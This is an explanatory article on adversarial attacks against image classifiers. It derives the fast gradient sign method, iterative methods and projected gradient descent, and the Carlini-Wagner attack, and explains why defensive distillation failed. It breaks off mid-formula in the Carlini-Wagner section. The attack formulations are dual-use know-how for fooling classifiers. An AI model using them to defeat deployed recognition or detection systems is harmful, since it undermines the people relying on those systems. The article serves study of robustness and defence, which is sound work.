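# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers and the failure of defensive distillation: the fast gradient sign method, the Carlini-Wagner attack and what the tests show

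## Image classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "7". It is usually a convolutional neural network trained on a large set of labelled pictures. These networks can be very accurate on ordinary pictures and still fail on pictures that someone has deliberately altered. A change too faint for a person to notice is often enough to turn a correct label into a wrong one. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) named such pictures adversarial examples. A procedure for producing them is called an attack.

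Two standard attacks are the fast gradient sign method, which computes its change to the image in a single step, and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which runs a longer search for the smallest change that works. Researchers have proposed many defences, and a good number looked strong until somebody tried a better attack. Defensive distillation is probably the best-known example. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, noted that it had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, then broke it with attacks that succeeded every time. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, describe the same pattern across the field and still list adversarial examples as a problem that needs more research.

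### From pixels to a label

A network takes a picture as a list of numbers. Carlini and Wagner write this list as $x$, which contains $n$ pixel intensities, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A grey picture $h$ pixels high and $w$ pixels wide has $n = hw$, and a colour picture of the same size has $n = 3hw$ because each pixel needs separate numbers for red, green and blue.

Most of the experiments use one of three image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels ($n = 784$). CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes, 32 by 32 pixels ($n = 3072$). ImageNet contains larger photographs, and the usual version of the task has 1,000 classes.

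A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products, so each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. AlexNet, the network whose success in the 2012 ImageNet contest set off the boom in deep learning, starts with 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels and three colours deep, which move four pixels at a time. Four more convolutional layers each process the previous layer's maps, and the network sets negative values to zero along the way. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every output depends on every input. The first turns 9,216 numbers into 4,096, the second produces another 4,096, and the third produces 1,000, one for each class.

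Those last numbers are the logits, $Z(x)$. They can be any size and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities $F(x)$:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The label $C(x)$ is the class with the highest probability. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the label is the first class. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities. Defensive distillation divides the logits by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. An ordinary classifier has a temperature of 1. The correct label, which may differ from the network's, is $C^*(x)$.

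### One loss, two gradients

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is on a given picture. The usual choice is cross-entropy loss, which for a picture with correct class $y$ is

$$\text{loss}(\theta, x, y) = -\log F(x)_y$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights. If the first class is correct in the example above, the loss is 0.41. If the third is correct, it is 2.41. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 1 has a loss of zero.

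The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes: how fast the loss rises as each number in some set goes up. Since the loss depends both on the weights and on the pixels, it has a gradient with respect to each. Training holds the pictures fixed and moves the weights so that the loss falls. An attack holds the weights fixed and moves the pixels so that it rises. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes, put the two problems in matching form:

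$$\min_\theta \; \text{loss}(\theta, x, y) \qquad\qquad \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \text{loss}(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the picture and $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. Both gradients come from backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output back towards the input. Continuing the calculation all the way to the picture gives the pixel gradient, so anyone who can train a network already has the tools to attack it.

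It is worth writing the pixel gradient out:

$$\nabla_x \text{loss} = \sum_i \big(F(x)_i - \mathbb{1}[i = y]\big)\, \nabla_x Z(x)_i$$

The bracketed term is the network's probability for class $i$, minus 1 if that class is the correct one. In the example, where the first class is correct, the three bracketed terms are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. When the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, every bracketed term is close to zero, and the pixel gradient can be close to zero too, even though the logits still depend strongly on the pixels.

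### What counts as an adversarial example

Take a picture $x$ that the network classifies correctly. A second picture $x'$ is an adversarial example if

1. it is a valid picture, with every pixel between 0 and 1;
2. it lies within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$;
3. the network gives it a wrong label, $C(x') \neq C^*(x)$;
4. its true class has not changed, $C^*(x') = C^*(x)$.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that requiring the network to get $x$ right is meant to exclude ordinary mistakes. Without this requirement, every test picture the network already gets wrong would count as a successful attack without any change.

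Condition 4 is hard to check because no formula gives the true class. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) handles this with an "oracle", an imagined authority, such as a human judge, that always knows the right answer. Most experiments have no judge, so researchers pick an $\varepsilon$ small enough that nobody would expect the true class to change, without checking further. This is safe when $\varepsilon$ is very small. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) notes that image files often store only 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier should not change its answer because of differences that the file format would discard.

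With larger changes the assumption can fail. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes a way to make it fail deliberately. The procedure takes a handwritten 8, finds the most similar training picture from another class (a 3, for instance), aligns the two, groups the pixels that differ into clusters, and copies the fewest clusters needed to make people read the 8 as a 3. A network that labels the result "3" is right, but a test that still lists the true class as "8" would record a successful attack. If the network keeps the label "8", it makes a real error of the opposite kind, because its label stays the same when the true class has changed. Researchers call these cases invariance-based adversarial examples. From here on, "adversarial example" means only an image whose true class stays the same while the network's label changes.

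Adversarial examples are also quite different from images with random noise. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST that misclassified about 2% of test digits. Random noise with a typical size of 0.06 per pixel left the error at 2.2%, while calculated changes of about the same size raised it to 100%. In another comparison, they added noise with a typical size of 1, the whole range from black to white. People could hardly read the digits, but about half were still labeled correctly.

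Random noise must be much larger than an adversarial change to alter a classifier's output, mostly for geometric reasons. If the boundary between two classes is flat and lies at distance $r$ from an image $x$, an attacker can reach it with a change of length $r$ directly towards it. In $n$ dimensions, a random change has only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its length in that direction, so it has to be about $\sqrt{n}$ times as long. That factor is 28 for MNIST and 55 for CIFAR-10. Real boundaries are not flat, but *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the theory to nonlinear classifiers, and *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) reports that bounds of this sort accurately predict how much noise deep image classifiers tolerate. Tolerance of random noise is therefore poor evidence that a classifier will withstand an attack.

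### Three ways to measure the change

Condition 2 needs a distance, and the literature uses three. Take a picture of four grey pixels and an altered copy:

$$x = (0.2,\ 0.5,\ 0.9,\ 0.4) \qquad x' = (0.3,\ 0.5,\ 0.7,\ 0.4)$$

The first pixel has gone up by 0.1, the third has gone down by 0.2, and the other two are as they were.

- **$L_0$** counts the pixels that differ. Here it is 2.
- **$L_2$** is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squares: $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.22$.
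- **$L_\infty$** is the largest change to any one pixel. Here it is 0.2.

The choice of distance matters because the three can rank the same changes differently. Moving all four pixels by 0.1 raises $L_0$ to 4 but lowers $L_2$ to 0.2 and $L_\infty$ to 0.1. An attacker with an $L_\infty$ limit will tend to change every pixel slightly, while one with an $L_0$ limit will change a few pixels drastically. A defence that works under one distance may give no protection under another. Carlini and Wagner say that none of the three matches human eyesight exactly; they use all three because earlier work did.

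Comparing distortion figures from older papers with newer ones can be misleading. Szegedy and colleagues report "average distortion", which is $L_2$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$, so a distortion of 0.058 on MNIST is the same change as an $L_2$ distance of 1.6.

### What the attacker wants and knows

A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong class $t$ and succeeds only if $C(x') = t$. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. In terms of the loss, the untargeted attacker pushes the loss for the correct label up, while the targeted attacker pulls the loss for $t$ down. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, and the reverse does not hold, so success rates for the two are not comparable. (The words themselves vary. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, speak of "error-specific" and "error-generic" attacks, and keep "targeted" for attacks on particular inputs or users.)

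Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's design and weights and can compute any gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the weights but may be able to submit pictures and read the labels or probabilities that come back. Vassilev and colleagues put a range of "gray-box" cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the design but not the weights. Biggio and Roli argue that even a black-box attacker always knows something about the system. Someone attacking an animal classifier, for example, knows that the inputs are pixels and that the training pictures showed animals.

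Testing a defence with white-box access comes closest to the worst case, though such access may seem unrealistic. A defence that relies on the attacker not knowing the model stops working when the weights leak or someone builds a good enough copy. Black-box tests are also useful, and sometimes reveal weaknesses that a badly chosen white-box attack misses.

### Where the idea came from

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli trace them to work on spam filters in 2004, which showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get a spam message past a linear filter while keeping it readable. Gradient-based attacks on image classifiers date from 2013, when two groups developed them independently.

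Biggio, Corona and colleagues came from computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017), they limited how far an input could be changed and used gradient descent to make the classifier as confidently wrong as possible within that limit. They altered a handwritten 3 so that a support vector machine (a standard classifier of the time) classified it as a 7, though it looked little like one. In a more practical test, they attacked a detector that identified malicious PDF files by counting keywords. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, and 5 to 10 additions were nearly always enough to get past a linear detector. An attacker who had no access to the detector and trained a substitute on 100 files did almost as well.

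Neural networks seemed to hold up much better in the same test because their output was almost flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack stopped after a few steps. When the researchers added a second term that drew the altered file towards typical harmless ones, the attack could continue and evaded the networks far more often, which showed that they had been vulnerable all along.

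Szegedy and colleagues worked on deep networks and turned the problem round. Instead of fixing the distance and maximising the error, they fixed the wrong label and looked for the nearest picture that receives it:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x + r) = t, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n$$

The condition on the label jumps between true and false, which makes the problem very hard to solve directly. They replaced the condition with a smooth loss term and minimised $c\,|r| + \text{loss}(x + r, t)$, with the pixels still confined to the range from 0 to 1 (the "box"). The constant $c$ sets the weight given to distance relative to missing the target. They used L-BFGS, a standard minimisation method that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients, and repeated it for different values of $c$ to find a close picture with the label they wanted. The fast gradient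 sign method is based on the fixed-budget version of the problem, and the Carlini-Wagner attack is based on the minimum-distance version.

The search worked on every picture tested. It made AlexNet classify all of a varied set of photographs as "ostrich", with an average distortion of 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

They also found that adversarial examples can transfer, meaning that an example made for one network sometimes fools another. To measure this, they split the MNIST training set in half and trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network on the other. Examples made for the first network caused 26% errors on the second and 5.9% on the third, while random noise of the same size caused between 2% and 3%. Scaling the changes up to a distortion of 0.1 raised those figures to 98% and 43%, with noise still below 3%.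 Transfer was therefore rather weak for the smallest changes that fooled the first network, but much stronger for larger ones. Later attacks on defended networks exploit this. None of the MNIST networks was convolutional. For convolutional networks, the 2013 evidence was the AlexNet photographs, which showed that adversarial examples exist but did not measure how well they transfer.

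## The fast gradient sign method

The search that Szegedy and colleagues used is slow because it solves an optimisation problem several times for every picture. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues published the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient calculation. They wanted to generate adversarial examples quickly enough to use them in training. Their theory of why adversarial examples exist also predicted that such a crude method should work.

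### Deriving the step

Write $g$ for the pixel gradient $\nabla_x \text{loss}(\theta, x, y)$, where $y$ is the correct label. For a small change $\delta$, the loss roughly follows a straight line:

$$\text{loss}(\theta, x + \delta, y) \approx \text{loss}(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

The attacker wants the sum on the right to be as large as possible, but may not move any pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. This limit applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker can settle the pixels one at a time. Pixel $i$ adds $g_i \delta_i$ to the loss. The best choice is $\delta_i = \varepsilon$ if the slope $g_i$ is positive and $\delta_i = -\varepsilon$ if it is negative. Doing this for every pixel gives

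$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \text{loss}(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where the sign function returns 1, −1 or 0. The predicted rise in the loss is $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Any pixel that lands outside the range from 0 to 1 goes back to the nearest valid value.

Suppose a four-pixel image $(0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4)$ has the loss gradient $(0.3, -0.02, 0.5, 0)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the new image is $(0.3, 0.4, 1.0, 0.4)$, and the loss should rise by about 0.082. The second pixel moves as far as the third, although its slope is 25 times smaller, because an $L_\infty$ budget limits each pixel separately, and moving one pixel less doesn't allow another to move more. Under an $L_2$ budget, the best step would be proportional to the gradient, so the third pixel would move 25 times as far as the second.

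The targeted form uses the loss for the chosen class $t$ and reverses the sign:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \text{loss}(\theta, x, t)\big)$$

FGSM's straight-line approximation causes no error that matters when the model is logistic regression. This model computes a weighted sum of the pixels and turns it into a probability for one of two classes. Its loss always rises as the sum moves toward the wrong class, so FGSM finds the change within the limit $\varepsilon$ that raises the loss most. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, FGSM raised the error to 99%.

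### The linearity argument

Their explanation starts from a weighted sum of this kind, $w \cdot x$, with one weight per pixel. Adding a change $\eta$ to the picture shifts the score by $w \cdot \eta$. If every pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, no two contributions cancel, and the shift is

$$w \cdot \eta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

where $m$ is the mean absolute weight and $n$ is the number of pixels. For an MNIST digit $n = 784$. With $m = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each pixel contributes only 0.01 on average, but the score moves by 7.84. In logistic regression that is enough to take a probability of 98% down to 2%. If all the weights have size 0.1, random signs would typically move the score by only about 0.28, the same factor of 28 that separates random noise from a calculated change on MNIST.

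The shift grows with the number of pixels, while the largest change to any one pixel stays at $\varepsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that a plain linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions. They extended the argument to deep networks, reasoning that engineers build these to behave fairly linearly because linear parts are easier to train. A ReLU, the most common unit in image networks, passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Designers also tune networks made of smoother units so that the units operate mostly in the range where they are nearly linear.

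This contradicted the first explanation of adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues had described them as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling would hardly ever hit, and attributed them to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number although a randomly chosen real number is almost never rational. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) turned this comparison into a classifier that labels numbers as positive or negative but gets every rational number wrong. It would pass any random test and still have an adversarial example arbitrarily close to every input. Tanay and Griffin point out that nobody had explained why training would produce anything like it.

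Goodfellow and colleagues gave two pieces of evidence that adversarial examples do not lie in isolated pockets. First, they took a handwritten 4 and plotted a trained network's logits as they varied $\varepsilon$ along the FGSM direction. The logits followed straight segments, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of $\varepsilon$, so the adversarial examples filled a broad region. Second, they made adversarial examples for a deep "maxout" network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, and compared different models' mistakes on them. When a shallow linear classifier was also wrong, it chose the same wrong class as the deep network 84.6% of the time. Isolated pockets would not explain why two different models agree so often. If both have learned something close to the same linear function, we would expect them to agree and adversarial examples to transfer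 between them.

### The original results

The 2014 tests were untargeted. They measured the model's error rate on altered test images and its average confidence in its wrong answers.

| Dataset and model | ε | Error rate | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, shallow softmax classifier | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST, maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| MNIST, shallow RBF network | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
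| CIFAR-10, convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

These are historical figures for small models. A change of 0.25 on MNIST is easy to see, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it was acceptable because each pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, and people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applies to preprocessed images whose values have a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it is not a tenth of the brightness range.

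The RBF network is an exception. Its units respond only to inputs near a learned template, which makes it strongly non-linear. FGSM still changed many of its labels, but its confidence, which averaged 60.6% on clean digits, fell sharply when it was wrong. That fits the linear account. However, RBF networks are also poor classifiers, and attempts to train deeper ones gave high error even on the training set.

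The best-known FGSM example uses a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM step with $\varepsilon = 0.007$, it labelled the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. (It labelled the pattern of signs alone "nematode", with 8.2% confidence.) *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) notes that the change is too small for an ordinary 8-bit PNG file to store. It exists only in the 32-bit numbers fed to the network. The example therefore shows how sensitive the network is, but nobody could have carried out that exact attack by sending an image file.

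Measuring how often the method works takes more than one photograph. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, gives an error rate of about 63–69% for FGSM on ImageNet, with $\varepsilon$ from 2 to 32 brightness steps out of 255. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) report that one FGSM step at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ cut an ordinary convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST from 99.2% to 6.4%.

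### How the linearity account has fared

Tanay and Griffin made the most direct objection to the argument. The shift $\varepsilon m n$ grows with the number of pixels, but so does the original score $w \cdot x$, which is a sum over the same pixels. If both grow at the same rate, a larger picture should be no easier to attack. They tested this by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and training a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had 2.7% error. Fooling them on 99% of digits took an $L_2$ change of 4.6 for the small pictures and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The test shows that pixel count alone does not cause the vulnerability, but it does not cover pictures that gain real information with size, because enlarged digits contain no more detail than the originals.

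They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every picture has random noise on its left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the noise. Moving a black-sided picture towards the other class turns its right half grey and then white, so the true class has changed by the time the label has firmly changed. Linear behaviour is therefore not sufficient to produce adversarial examples, contrary to what Goodfellow and colleagues had written. Tanay and Griffin proposed instead that real images occupy a thin sheet in the space of all possible pictures. A boundary can separate the classes well along the sheet but tilt so far that it lies close to the sheet, so that a small step off the sheet crosses the boundary.

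None of this settles whether deep networks are nearly linear over the distances that matter, and the measurements seem to conflict. Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, for the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found that the target's logit rose almost linearly along it (correlation above 0.9). A ReLU network is exactly linear until some unit switches on or off, and Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, computed every point on a line where that happens. If the strict version of the theory were right, an image and its FGSM example would lie in the same linear region. But the line between them crossed many regions, usually more than a line in a random direction did, and the gradient changed by more than 250% on average along the way.

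These findings are less contradictory than they look. A logit can climb fairly steadily along one line while the full gradient, which has a component for every pixel, changes a lot in other directions. The two teams also followed different lines, since Carlini and Wagner used examples from their own optimisation attack. But Sotoudeh and Thakur's result rules out the literal claim that the function is linear all the way from an image to its adversarial example.

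A looser version of the claim has held up better. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that for two-layer networks with random weights, a single gradient step flips the output with high probability. The step is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ as long as the input, where $d$ is the input's dimension. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to other activation functions. These networks are untrained, so overfitting cannot explain their fragility. However, trained image classifiers differ greatly from random networks, so the results may not carry over to them.

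Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, describe the cause of adversarial examples as still under debate. A network is highly non-linear across the whole input space and exactly linear within one ReLU region. At the distance of a typical adversarial example, they argue, it is almost linear, meaning that the gradient changes little compared with its own size. They proved this for two-layer networks trained on data confined to a low-dimensional subspace, in directions that leave the subspace. If a network were linear, the distance to each wrong class would be the gap in logits divided by the length of the difference between the two logit gradients. They ranked the wrong classes by this ratio and targeted only the nine with the smallest values. On the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models they tested, this attack fooled the model on every image where AutoAttack,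 a standard suite of four attacks, succeeded and on some where it failed, with about a fifth of the computation. These results suggest that a linear approximation is good enough to choose a target class, though it may not fully explain why adversarial examples lie so close to the original images.

### What one step misses

Carlini and Wagner describe FGSM as designed to be "fast, rather than optimal". It moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the full $\varepsilon$ instead of searching for the smallest change that alters the label. On MNIST, a change of 0.25 to all 784 pixels has an $L_2$ length of 7, while the minimum-distance search by Szegedy and colleagues found changes of about 1.6 on one of their networks. An attacker can try several values of $\varepsilon$ and keep the smallest that works, but the pixels still all move by the same amount.

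FGSM can also overshoot, because the gradient gives the slope of the loss at the original image but not where that slope changes. Suppose that moving a distance $s$ in the FGSM direction changes the loss by $s - 5s^2$. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.05, the maximum in this direction. A step of 0.3 lowers the loss to 0.15 below its starting value, so a larger budget can make the attack worse.

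Similar curvature may explain a result in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, on all 50,000 validation images. One FGSM step with $\varepsilon = 2$ (out of 255) halved its accuracy, and raising $\varepsilon$ to 32 reduced it very little further. Accuracy fell towards zero only as $\varepsilon$ approached 128, by which point people could not recognise the images either. Mądry and colleagues found another sign of curvature. Some successful changes point partly against the gradient at the original image, so a single FGSM step from that image cannot find them.

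The last way FGSM can fail is through rounding. Small gradients are not a problem in themselves, because the sign function discards size and a slope of $10^{-30}$ moves a pixel as far as a slope of 1. But $\text{sign}(0) = 0$, so if the computed gradient is exactly zero everywhere, then $x' = x$ and the attack returns the original picture, whatever the budget. In exact arithmetic this would be rare, since softmax never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. However, computers usually store these numbers in 32 bits, and the smallest positive number in that format is about $10^{-45}$. A class whose logit trails the top one by more than about 104 therefore gets a probability of exactly zero. If every wrong class trails by that much, all the bracketed terms in the pixel gradient vanish, and FGSM fails on an image that may have an adversarial example close by. This problem matters in practice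 because defensively distilled networks have unusually large logits.

### Taking many steps

The obvious remedy for overshooting is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin and colleagues called this the basic iterative method. With pixel values from 0 to 255, it works as follows:

1. Start from the original image, $x_0 = x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image $x_k$.
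3. Move every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Bring back any pixel that is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 255.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

In one line,

$$x_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \text{loss}(\theta, x_k, y))\big)$$

"Adversarial examples in the physical world" used $\alpha = 1$ and set the number of rounds to the smaller of $\varepsilon + 4$ and $1.25\varepsilon$, which gives 10 rounds for $\varepsilon = 8$. A pixel that starts at 100 must stay between 92 and 108. If its gradient is positive in all ten rounds, it climbs to 108 and stays there. If the gradient turns negative after three rounds, it climbs to 103 and comes back down. FGSM would send it to 108 in both cases. In the one-direction example above, steps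 of 0.04 would carry the attacker up to the peak at 0.1 and then back and forth around it.

The targeted form again reverses the sign. Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability, because untargeted attacks on ImageNet often produce uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. This targeted version made Inception v3 misclassify most images even at small $\varepsilon$. The untargeted iterative method beat FGSM for $\varepsilon$ below 48 and stopped improving above that value.

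Taking many steps instead of one helps most in targeted attacks. When Carlini and Wagner targeted randomly chosen classes on Inception v3, FGSM reached the target for 2% of images at any $\varepsilon$ they tried, while the iterative version reached it for 99%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a more general form of the same loop. (The "descent" is on the negative of the loss, so the loss itself goes up.) After each step it projects the picture, which means moving it to the nearest point within the budget. For an $L_\infty$ budget this is the clipping in step 4. For an $L_2$ budget it means shrinking the whole change to length $\varepsilon$ if it is longer. In the version that Mądry and colleagues made standard, the attack starts from a random point within the budget, and the attacker can repeat it from many starting points and keep the result that is worst for the classifier. For MNIST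 they used $\varepsilon = 0.3$ with 40 steps of 0.01, and for CIFAR-10 a budget of 8 brightness levels with 7 to 20 steps of 2 levels each.

Random starts address the worry that the loop might get stuck on a minor peak of the loss. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of several images. It ended at many different places, but the final losses were closely bunched, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The experiments don't prove this, and the researchers acknowledged that there might be isolated higher peaks that gradient methods are unlikely to find.

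For small budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find nearly the same perturbation. PGD's extra steps matter more on networks trained to resist attack. One such CIFAR-10 network kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. A similarly trained MNIST network kept 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the robustness of both.

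PGD is still commonly used. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, used the untargeted form to test LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, two models that answer questions about images. Llama was less accurate on clean images, but its accuracy fell by less under attack. Like FGSM, PGD depends on the computed gradient. A random start can help when the gradient is zero at the original image, but if the gradient is zero everywhere within the budget, no step changes the image, wherever the attack starts.

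## The Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD work within a fixed budget. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner returned to the minimum-distance problem that Szegedy and colleagues had posed three years earlier. They still minimised a weighted sum of distance and loss, but changed the loss, the handling of pixel limits, the optimiser and the way of choosing the constant $c$. They built three attacks, one each for $L_2$, $L_0$ and $L_\infty$. The $L_2$ attack is the basis for the other two. The $L_0$ attack calls it repeatedly, and the $L_\infty$ attack reuses most of its parts.

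All three are targeted. To get an untargeted result, an attacker can run the attack against every wrong class and keep the closest picture.

### From a constraint to a penalty

For a picture $x$ and a target class $t$, the exact problem is

$$\text{minimise } D(x, x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

where $D$ is one of the three distances. The label condition is again the hard part. A tiny change to $\delta$ almost always leaves the label as it was, so gradient descent has no slope to follow towards $t$.

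Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition with a function $f$ that changes gradually and is zero or negative exactly when the network assigns the label $t$. They then moved $f$ into the quantity to be minimised:

$$\text{minimise } D(x, x+\delta) + c \cdot f(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

*DASH* (2025), a paper on combining several attacks, describes the Carlini-Wagner attack as placing a soft limit on the change to the image, whereas PGD sets a hard budget.

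A one-pixel example shows what $c$ does. Let the distance term be $\delta^2$, and let $f$ fall linearly from 1 to 0 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1, then stay at 0. For $c = 1$, the sum $\delta^2 + c(1-\delta)$ is smallest at $\delta = 0.5$, so the search stops halfway and the label doesn't change. For $c = 2$, the minimum is at $\delta = 1$, just far enough to change the label. The minimum stays there for any larger $c$, because increasing $\delta$ further adds distance without lowering $f$.

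Although any sufficiently large $c$ would work in theory, a large $c$ on a real network can make the search end at a needlessly distant picture, because the first steps go wherever $f$ falls fastest, almost regardless of distance. Carlini and Wagner tried values from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST. The attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1 and always succeeded with $c$ above 1, but with larger changes. They settled on the smallest $c$ that works. In 70% of cases this gave a distance within 5% of the best they could get from any $c$, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

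### The logit gap and the margin κ

The function they chose compares logits:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

The inner part is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. It is positive when another class has the largest logit and negative when the target does. The outer maximum stops $f$ from falling below $-\kappa$, so once the target leads by $\kappa$, increasing its lead does not reduce $f$ further.

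Take three classes, with the second as the target. The table follows a picture as the attack changes it.

| Logits | Target's probability | Gap | $f$ with κ = 0 | $f$ with κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 1 | 4.7% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3.5, 3.5, 1 | 48.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5, 4.5, 1 | 85.8% | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 2, 6, 1 | 97.6% | −4 | 0 | −2 |

With κ = 0, $f$ stops falling at the tie, and the distance term keeps the picture close to the class boundary. With κ = 2, the attack continues until the target leads by 2. In both cases, $f$ falls no further in the last row. A larger κ therefore gives a more confident mistake but requires a larger change to the picture. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 when they wanted the closest adversarial example.

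Larger values of κ help adversarial examples transfer to other networks. An image that has only just crossed one network's decision boundary may still be on the correct side of another's. To test this, Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, and raised κ from 0 to 40 on the first. The share of examples that also fooled the second rose roughly linearly until κ reached 20, where it levelled off near 100%. At κ = 20, the first network assigns the target class about 485 million times the probability of the runner-up. The margin is measured in logits, so the same κ is a weaker requirement for a network whose logits are generally larger.

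Because $f$ skips the softmax, its gradient avoids the rounding to zero that can stop FGSM and PGD. This allowed the attack to work on defensively distilled networks.

### Keeping the pixels valid

Every pixel must stay between 0 and 1. Szegedy and colleagues had used a version of L-BFGS that handles such limits directly, but most optimisers used to train neural networks do not. Carlini and Wagner compared three ways to enforce the limits with these optimisers.

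*Projected gradient descent* takes an ordinary gradient descent step and then clips each pixel to the valid range. This can work badly with optimisers that use momentum, where each step depends partly on earlier ones, because clipping changes the image without updating the stored momentum.

*Clipped gradient descent* lets the pixel variables go out of range and clips them only inside $f$. If a variable drifts to 1.3, the network receives 1.0, and it still receives 1.0 if the variable moves to 1.29. $f$ therefore has zero slope there, so its gradient doesn't move the variable back into range, even if a darker pixel would help the attack.

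The *change of variables* avoids both problems. The search runs over a new variable $w$, with one unrestricted number per pixel, and computes the picture from it:

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

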